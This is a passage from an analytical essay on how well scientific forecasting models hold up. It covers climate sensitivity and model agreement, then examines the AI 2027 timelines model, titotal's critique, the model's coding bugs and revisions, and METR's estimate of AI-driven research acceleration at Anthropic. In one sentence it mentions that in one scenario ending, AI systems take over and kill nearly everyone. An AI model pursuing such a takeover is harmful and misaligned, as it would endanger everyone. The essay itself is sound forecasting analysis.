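In the climate models compared for the IPCC's 2021 report, equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous generation. The IPCC judged from several kinds of evidence that the true value was likely between 2.5 and 4 °C. By that estimate, a number of the new models were too sensitive.

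A climate model can match past warming and still have the wrong sensitivity, because nobody knows exactly how much aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, have cooled the Earth. Suppose greenhouse gases have added 3 watts per square metre, aerosols have removed 1 and the world has warmed by 1 °C. The sensitivity is then 0.5 °C per watt. If aerosols have removed 1.5 watts instead, the sensitivity is 0.67 °C per watt. Both versions fit the past, but with 6 watts from greenhouse gases and no aerosols, the first predicts 3 °C of warming and the second predicts 4 °C.

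Calibration can make this worse, as the American climate model CESM2 shows. Its climate sensitivity is 5.3 °C, well above its predecessor's. Andrew Gettelman and colleagues reported in 2019 that part of the increase came from changing the model so that it reproduced the 20th-century temperature trend. Two years later, Jiang Zhu and colleagues used CESM2 to simulate the last ice age. The simulated planet cooled by more than 11 °C, well beyond the estimates from geological evidence, and they concluded that the model's projections of future warming were probably too high.

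The IPCC responded by no longer relying on a simple average of the models for global temperature, and instead combined their projections with observed warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity. In 2022 Hausfather and other climate scientists advised researchers who study the effects of warming to do something similar. These researchers could leave out models whose transient response fell outside the likely range, or ask what happens at 2 °C of warming, whenever that comes, instead of in 2080.

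The double-counting objection applies to this use of past data, since the modellers had already seen the temperature record. But a failure to match the record could still be evidence against a model. For models like CESM2, which had been adjusted to match the record, the ice age was a much better test.

### Why climate models did better

Climate projections and groundwater forecasts both depend on what people will do, and both had large errors when forecasters guessed wrong about it. Forcing in the IPCC's 1990 projection grew 55% faster than actual forcing. So the share of error that comes from inputs can't explain much of the difference between the two track records. The more important difference is how much error remains after correcting for the inputs.

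The climate models did better than the Arizona model partly because of the choice of test. Hausfather and colleagues tested only the average temperature of the whole planet, whereas Konikow tested water levels in 77 wells. If Konikow had corrected the model's pumping figures and looked only at the average change in water level, the Arizona model would have done well too, because errors in those figures accounted for the average error. Climate models are also much less reliable for rainfall in a particular region than for global temperature.

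Conservation laws help both fields, but they help more with a global average. Energy enters and leaves the Earth almost entirely as radiation, which satellites can measure, and moving heat from one place to another doesn't change the total. An aquifer's water must also balance, but water can enter it from above, below and the sides. At Sundre, the forecast and the audit both accounted for all the water pumped, as conservation of mass requires, but they disagreed about where it came from.

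Conditions also moved less far beyond what scientists had tested than they did in Nebraska. Carbon dioxide rose by about a quarter between 1970 and 2017, well within the range over which physicists had measured its absorption of infrared radiation in the laboratory. The world warmed by less than 1 °C, and the response to forcing is nearly proportional over such a small change. In Nebraska, heavy pumping brought in sources of water that had hardly mattered during calibration. The good record of climate models is therefore strong evidence for their forecasts of the next few tenths of a degree of warming, but weaker evidence for their forecasts of a world 4 °C warmer, where clouds and ice sheets may respond differently.

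Oreskes wrote in 2003 that all the available evidence suggested long-term forecasts were likely to be wrong. That was too pessimistic about global temperature, but her warning is still sound for forecasts of local detail and for systems in which new processes can take over.

### When models agree

With no future data to check against, scientists often take agreement among models as a reason for confidence. Pirtle and colleagues (2010), in *What Does It Mean When Climate Models Agree?*, argue that its value depends on how independent the models are. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If each of N models has a typical error σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

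σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Suppose 30 models each have a typical error of 1 °C. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by only about 0.18 °C. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 0.72 °C, which is about as accurate as the average of two independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the error can't fall below 0.71 °C. The spread of the models doesn't reveal this problem, because it reflects only the errors they don't share.

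Climate models are far from independent, because modelling centres borrow code from each other and build new versions from old ones. Reto Knutti and colleagues drew up a family tree of the models in 2013 and found that those from the same centre or with the same atmospheric code tended to produce similar climates. Counting every model equally therefore gives more weight to families with more members.

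Models can share a mistake without sharing any code. Five of the 1970s projections in Hausfather and colleagues' study had an implied transient climate response at the high end of the observed range, probably because all five assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly. Their agreement reflected that assumption as well as the physics they had right, so anyone who took it as independent confirmation would have put too much trust in an overestimated response.

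Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they differ in their most doubtful assumption. If models with very different treatments of clouds give similar warming, the result probably doesn't depend on one treatment. Modellers can also vary the uncertain parameters of a single model and see which results still hold. Neither method tests the effect of a process that every model omits. Before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, atmospheric chemists thought reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles were unimportant and left them out of their models. Those reactions were the main reason the hole formed, and the models had badly underestimated how fast the ozone would disappear.

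## The AI 2027 timelines model, tested by these standards

Climate and groundwater modellers can start from conservation laws and decades of measurements, but people who forecast AI progress have no such laws and only a few years of data. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within about a year. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. The group published several quantitative forecasts alongside the scenario, including a simulation of about 300 lines of code that estimates when AI will outdo the best programmers.

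Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built this model with the forecasting company FutureSearch and describe it in *Timelines Forecast*. The model predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. An AI company could run 30 copies of such a system for each of its research engineers using 5% of its computing power, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The model gave 2027 as one of the most likely years. That year hasn't arrived, so critics have had to test the model by reading its code and comparing its curves with past data. The most thorough attempt is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal.

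### What METR measures

The forecast relies on the time horizon, a measure that the AI evaluation organisation METR introduced in March 2025. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, METR fits an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

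success rate = 1 / (1 + (L/H)ᵏ)

where L is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found that the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% one, which corresponds to a k of about 0.86. A system with a 50% horizon of 75 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. It would succeed at only 20% of tasks that take a person a little over six hours.

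The human times come only from people who finished the task, and some are estimates. Daniel Filan, then at METR, described an odd consequence in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland. A task that only one person in 10,000 can do counts as a one-hour task if that person takes an hour.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. From 2024 it doubled about every three and a half months, although this figure is based on few data points.

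The longest tasks in METR's set take people about 30 hours, while the forecast requires horizons of hundreds or thousands of hours. METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained and most human projects of that length involve collaboration. The measure has also become less precise as AI has improved. METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best systems could already do nearly all of them. The newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of one of these systems, Claude Opus 4.6.

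### From a trend to a date

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's trend until the 80% horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon needed was 1.5 months of work, or about 250 hours. Lifland's was 10 years, or 20,000 hours, because he expected AI to do better on METR's tasks than on real projects, where feedback is often poor.

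The starting horizon is 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the exponential version of the model, the doubling time stays the same. In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential version 10% more. The program picks one version at random for each run and draws most other values from probability distributions:

| Input | Lifland (80% range) | Jurkovic (80% range) |
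|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Chance of exponential, superexponential, subexponential | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
| Speed of algorithmic research with a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |
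| Companies' lead over their public releases | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |

The median of Lifland's runs was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2033.

As with the Monte Carlo runs for the copper bar, these ranges include only the uncertainty that the modellers put in. Every run used the same starting horizon and the same 10%. The starting horizon has little effect, since halving it adds 4.5 months to the exponential curve and less than two months to the superexponential one. But the results depend heavily on the 10%, as the curve's equation shows.

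### A curve that becomes infinite

The write-up describes the superexponential curve in words, and titotal worked out the equation. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T₀ and each later one takes a fraction a less than the one before. The doublings then take T₀, T₀(1 − a), T₀(1 − a)² and so on. These times form a geometric series, so n doublings take

t = T₀ [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a

Solving for n gives

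n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a)

The horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the starting horizon. As a function of time, it is therefore

H(t) = H₀ (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when a is 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/a. With the model's central values, this happens after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. It would take 90 months if a were 0.05 and 30 months if a were 0.15.

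The table gives the time each curve takes to reach the required horizon, before any speedup of research and without the extra months for speed and cost:

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 250 hours | 206 months | 45 months |

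The last row is based on a test by a Reddit user, who changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. An AI system with a starting horizon sixty billion times shorter should have needed much longer.

titotal accepts that a formula can break down eventually and still be a reasonable approximation for a few years, but wanted strong evidence for such an unusual one. The authors answered in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025. They argue that the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. For the curve to pass through 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the first doubling from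 15 nanoseconds would have to take about 16 years. The curve would then become infinite after about 163 years. This answers the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the 10%, which still determines how soon the curve becomes infinite from today's horizon.

### The bug behind a bad backcast

The model also assumes that AI will speed up AI research. It measures the distance left to a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 pace, then moves forward one day at a time. Half of progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and AI help speeds up only the algorithms. With Lifland's central values, the published code calculated the speed of algorithmic research, V, as

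V = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)ˢ

where s is the share of the distance already covered. The overall speed of progress is the average of V and 1. Even the "exponential" version is therefore faster than exponential in calendar time, and the authors have since added a note saying so.

titotal ran this part of the model backwards. It implied an overall speed of about 0.6 in 2022, which would make progress in 2025 about 66% faster. But Jurkovic had estimated in the write-up that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. A speed below 1 also makes no sense here, because it would mean that AI tools had slowed research down in 2022.

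titotal blamed an unjustified equation. Lifland later explained that the code did not do what he had intended. He had meant to apply the exponential growth only to the part of V above 1:

V = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)ˢ

The speed in this version never falls below 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it is 1.87, compared with 3.06 in the published code. With Jurkovic's central values, the superexponential curve requires about 33 months of progress at the 2024 pace, including the four months for speed and cost. The published code completes that progress in about 20 months, and the intended formula would take about 23. Across all of Lifland's runs, the bug made the median about nine months too early.

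An outsider couldn't have told whether this was a coding mistake or a bad assumption, because the write-up contained no equation. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote only that progress would speed up exponentially between its initial and final rates. The faulty code fits that description, so checking it against the write-up wouldn't have exposed the bug. The backcast revealed it, but Lifland could have found it without any data by using a standard verification test, working out the halfway value by hand and comparing it with the program's.

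### The benchmark that never enters the simulation

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which he and Jurkovic called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR also made. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores so far, which had reached about 0.6. They assumed scores would level off at around 2.0. The curve reached 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average, in 2026.

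From that point, the method extends the time horizon until AI can do coding projects that take people weeks. It then adds estimates of how long AI will take to overcome its remaining weaknesses, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
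| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 24.5 | 16.6 | 61.9 |

titotal read the code and found that the fitted RE-Bench curve wasn't in it. The program instead used dates supplied by each forecaster. The fit gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, but Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first accused the team of leaving this input out of the write-up, then found it in a table and apologised. The AI Futures Project agreed that the write-up should have been clearer and added a sentence saying the fit only informed the dates. It defended the use of judgement, but largely accepted that the RE-Bench step served no purpose and removed it from its next model.

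titotal also objected to the assumed ceiling of 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the best fit implied that AI scores had already almost peaked. The authors have the better argument here. About a tenth of the human attempts had scored above 1.22, so the tasks clearly allowed higher scores than AI had reached, and an S-shaped curve fitted to early data says very little about where it will level off.

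The gap estimates are a bigger weakness because nobody can test them yet. FutureSearch's estimates add up to nearly four times Jurkovic's. The same method gave a median of 2032 with FutureSearch's estimates, 2028 with Lifland's and 2027 with Jurkovic's. After allowing for factors outside the model, FutureSearch's forecasters arrived at 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz attributes the disagreement to different views of what AI companies would have to achieve.

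The best-known graph, on the AI 2027 website, showed a curve rising through METR's data to a time horizon of years by early 2027, but neither method produced that curve. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the simulation used 10%. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland told titotal that he had meant the curve only to give a rough sense of the model.

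titotal noticed that the doublings on the graph didn't shrink by a constant share. Going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half, and the next doubling took only about a year. The project later found another bug, which had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of the horizon itself. By then two of the scenario's authors, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, had shown new METR results close to the curve as modest support for their forecast.

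The AI Futures Project apologised but thinks titotal exaggerated the harm. In 2025 the curve was higher than the model's typical run, so the new results would have seemed to support early dates even more if the project had used the real model. This is a fair point about which way the mistake misled readers. But a match with a hand-made curve does not test the simulation, and readers could not have known that the two were different.

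### Two curves through eleven points

titotal's other tests compared the model with METR's measurements. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted the eleven data points almost equally well. One was the superexponential formula with a first doubling time of 0.39 years and an a of 8.4%, which becomes infinite after 4.6 years, before 2030. The other also grows faster than exponentially but reaches a horizon of only a few months by then. This is the nonuniqueness that Oreskes and colleagues described, and here the models that fit the past disagree about the very thing the forecast is for.

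titotal then drew six curves and gave a story for each, without endorsing any. In one, progress keeps accelerating and a superhuman coder arrives in 2026. In another, METR's seven-month doubling time continues and it arrives in 2031 or 2035, depending on whose threshold applies. In a third, progress stalls and it never arrives. The authors said they liked this part of the critique and that it would have suited their own blog.

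They disagree about how much a poor fit to the past should count against a model. With the central values and the published code, the superexponential curve fitted METR's earlier data badly. Correcting the speedup bug greatly improved its fit and worsened the exponential curve's. A rough calculation without any speedups shows why. GPT-3, from 2020, had an 80% horizon of about two seconds on METR's measure, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15 minutes about 57 months later. The superexponential curve takes 69 months to make the same increase, and the exponential curve takes 40.

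The modelers say the good fit was largely luck, because they hadn't checked it before publishing. That makes it a better test of the curve's shape, since they can't have chosen the 10% to produce the match. The test isn't entirely independent, though, because they partly based the doubling time on the same METR data. They also doubt that a two-second horizon means much, and they point out that METR's trend joins three benchmarks with different kinds of tasks. They consider even the recent acceleration only weak evidence for a superexponential curve, so the main support for the curve has to come from theory.

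### Why growth might be faster than exponential

The first theoretical argument behind the AI 2027 model is that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite time horizon. METR measures horizons by how long tasks take people, so an AI that could do at least 80% of tasks of every length would have no finite 80% horizon. If AI reaches that level with a finite amount of computing power and algorithmic progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers made the same argument in their original paper.

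titotal doubts that infinite horizons are reasonable and notes that the April write-up did not fully endorse the argument. Lifland and Jurkovic had conceded there that success might keep falling as tasks get longer, as it does for people, in which case the horizon would stay finite. By December the authors thought an infinite horizon more likely. Their definition gives the AI more time and computing power for longer tasks, so a system that plans better than people might even do relatively better on them.

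This argument is sound if AI does become better than people at tasks of every length, but it doesn't establish when growth will speed up. The horizon could grow exponentially for decades first. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Lifland why the horizon should become infinite in 2027 and not, for example, in 2053. Lifland replied that the approach's two biggest limitations were the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and the wide disagreement about what horizon a superhuman coder needs.

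The second argument is that longer tasks rely more on general skills. An AI has to learn many separate pieces of knowledge to get from one-minute to two-minute tasks, but very long tasks depend more on planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes, which help with almost any project. An AI that can do a 1,000-year task should therefore need little more to do a 2,000-year one. titotal replies that AI learns from examples, and short tasks have far more examples and tutorials. An amateur following tutorials might manage a one-week job, but a one-year job needs someone with years of experience.

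Neither side has measured how much harder each doubling is. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, going from one to two months of work takes about 63% as long as going from one to two days. Lifland later estimated some of these differences from his own coding experience, before working out what they implied for the curve. His comparison of hours with weeks implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling, and his comparison of weeks with years implied about 30%. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%. Lifland concluded that the formula was too aggressive for short tasks compared with long ones, but he kept it because he had found no better formula that was equally simple.

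The authors withdrew a third argument, which was that growth should be faster because companies now release models sooner after training them. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after training, and Grok 3 only one month after. titotal pointed out that shorter delays bring release dates closer together, which makes progress look faster than it was.

### Whether a flawed model is worth publishing

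The AI Futures Project had offered to pay people who found mistakes, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting the problems they raised, and a few the authors found themselves, moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of this change came from a May 2025 update that allowed for diminishing returns to research and made the 10% uncertain. titotal called the second change a clear improvement but thought that most of the original objections still applied.

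They still disagree about what to do with such a model. titotal wants a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good match with data before people base decisions on it, and thinks this one has neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, and would rather people made plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

The AI 2027 team answers that many decisions depend on AI timelines whether or not people think about them. Someone who goes to law school, for example, gives up a lot now for benefits that may never come if AI takes over the work. Ignoring the question means assuming the change is far away. Lifland thinks a model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. He also told titotal that the forecast was probably the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve it. The team compares its work to war games that armies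 use to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects them to predict the war exactly.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided mostly with the authors on this question, although he thought titotal's critique was excellent in substance. He agreed that the model understated its uncertainty, that the backcast of research speed was wrong and that the gaps were mostly guesses. He took the nanosecond test as a sign that something was wrong with the model, but only for starting horizons nobody would use. He dismissed the dispute about the RE-Bench ceiling as a nitpick because any ceiling well above human performance gives similar results.

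Zvi's main objection was that titotal judged the forecast by the standards of physics. No model of AI progress can meet those standards, and he thought people still have to make decisions using the best probabilities they can get. He also saw little need for the superexponential curve to fit the past, because it describes something that will mostly happen later. But if so, its fit to the past can't count in its favour either. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, likewise praised the technical work but found titotal too confident about the philosophical conclusions.

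The law-school example shows that people need some view about timelines, but not that this simulation improves on the view they would otherwise have. Whether it does depends on the use, as Parker argues for models in general. The most modest claim made for the model, that 2027 was a plausible year, held up fairly well after the corrections, since Lifland still got a probability of more than 10% by the end of 2027 after removing the superexponential curve and keeping his other assumptions. The model is much less useful for choosing between 2027 and 2032, because forecasters who used the same method got both dates by making different guesses about the gaps. In December 2025 the write-up gained a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

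## How forecasting models of AI progress have done against events

The AI 2027 scenario contained dozens of predictions for 2025 and 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared many of them with events. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, they estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

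The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.

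The total depends on how the graders average the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories, which gave 58 to 66%. Counting each prediction separately, which they considered a worse guide, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90%. By then the graders had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain part of the rise. They were also grading their own predictions, though they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

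METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the AI 2027 website. Anyone relying on that graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule, although it was on schedule compared with the output of the model's code.

The figure of 1.04 shows that the model predicted the near-term pace well, but it provides almost no evidence about the shape of the curve, which determines the forecast date. With the model's first doubling time of 4.5 months, steady doubling multiplies the horizon by 4.0 in nine months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the factor is 4.3. METR can't measure horizons precisely enough to distinguish these factors, yet the two curves reach Lifland's threshold three years apart.

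### A model with a feedback loop

By the time of the grading, the group had already replaced the April 2025 model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a single simulation that covers AI progress both before and after coding is automated. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company that triples its computing power and finds a method that needs half as much for the same result has six times as much effective compute as before.

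The simulation runs in a loop:

1. Human engineers and AI agents together supply coding labour.
2. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one.
4. What it learns makes the software more efficient, although each further improvement is harder to find.
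5. Better software and more computing power raise effective compute, which makes the AI better at coding and at research, and the loop starts again.

Unlike in the April 2025 model, the time horizon depends on effective compute rather than on the calendar, so it grows more slowly if companies slow their chip purchases. The model calculates the research speedup from the loop, so it no longer uses the formula that contained Lifland's bug. The loop also adds many parameters that nobody has measured well, such as how fast research taste improves.

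The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. This estimate later turned out to be the model's main weakness.

The main milestone is now the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters' median dates have moved several times:

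| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row covers a harder milestone, an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

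The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. Measurements of new systems had continued METR's faster recent trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement could have shown which threshold was right. At a steady four-month doubling time, the lower threshold brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

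### Three methods, one date

In August, Lifland and his co-authors acknowledged that the new model still had two of its predecessor's weaknesses: the horizon required for automated coding was unknown, and the shape of the curve was disputed. They therefore added two other ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder has to be.

Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A simple version assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess over 1 at 5 months, and the uplift needed for the Automated Coder milestone at 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

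The current uplift was very uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, the average answer was 4. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The modellers extended this relationship to the revenue they guessed a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

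All three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues called this "a somewhat encouraging sign" about the robustness of their forecasts, but stressed that they were still very uncertain. Kokotajlo was struck that the three answers had agreed independently, and became slightly more confident in the result.

The methods weren't very independent, though. The same person guessed the endpoint for each method, and each endpoint describes one imagined event. Someone who expects automated coding within two years will tend to find thresholds about two years away plausible. The modellers recognised that they might have unconsciously confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his.

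The three methods also fed into the same simulation, with the same assumptions about computing power, research taste and diminishing returns. Disagreement between them could have exposed a badly chosen threshold but not a mistake in what they shared, a limit that also applies to climate models that share an assumption. The disagreement between forecasters was a better sign of the uncertainty. Kokotajlo's median was more than two years earlier than Lifland's, and Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

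### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a new estimate contradicting part of the simulation that the three methods had shared. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had let METR see internal data that outsiders normally can't.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

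The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 until then:

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

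The confidence interval covers only the scatter in the data under one method. The choice of method matters more at the lower end, where a figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. To explain the figure of 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

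METR then guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a judgement it called substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its conclusions and listed what was missing. Even with full access, it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

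METR's published case is therefore weaker than its private one, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the redactions to mean that a stronger case exists. That is plausible, since METR said what it relied on and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was willing to disagree with the company. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But a reader who wants to test a simulation against data needs the data itself, and the judgement of a trusted organisation is a poor substitute.

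### Keeping the runs that match

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) applied METR's findings to their model and concluded that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the pace it would otherwise have had. Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces this figure. A pace of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives a pace of about 1.7. Applying the same 80% to the values that would not have surprised METR gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.6.

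In August, even the earliest of their forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. By their estimate, the speedup was also five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although progress on most of the scenario's other measures was behind schedule.

If a model correctly gave each of ten independent events a 4% chance, at least one of them would still happen about a third of the time. But this forecast concerned the model's central mechanism, the effect of AI on AI research, and the modellers accepted that the model had been wrong.

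One group of forecasters kept the existing model and its parameter distributions, but discarded every run that didn't show a speedup of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later, because runs that matched only the November figure had typically been accelerating faster than the two figures together imply.

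Several simpler calculations gave later dates. A straight-line extrapolation of recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertain parameters. Extrapolating the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

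They also looked for the cause of the error, considering both different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but the analysis was highly preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions. This is the Duhem problem, and it affects how to interpret the surviving runs. If the parameters were wrong, the surviving runs have better ones and their dates deserve attention, but if the equations were wrong, these are just the runs whose errors happened to produce 1.7.

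The size of the gap gives some idea of where to look. Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of about 2.5 by November. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress requires far more. Algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power for training, so Cotra reckons they would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research speed is proportional to

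√(labour × experiment compute)

and making it two to three times as fast with the usual amount of compute takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Either the August estimate of uplift was much too low, or AI accounts for less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thought.

### Other explanations for the same graph

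Cotra's estimate of ten is close to the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But the staff gave those answers as emoji reactions in informal polls, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first accepted METR's findings but later came to doubt the figure. Tadepalli calculates that even an uplift of 7 would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up the best AI models.

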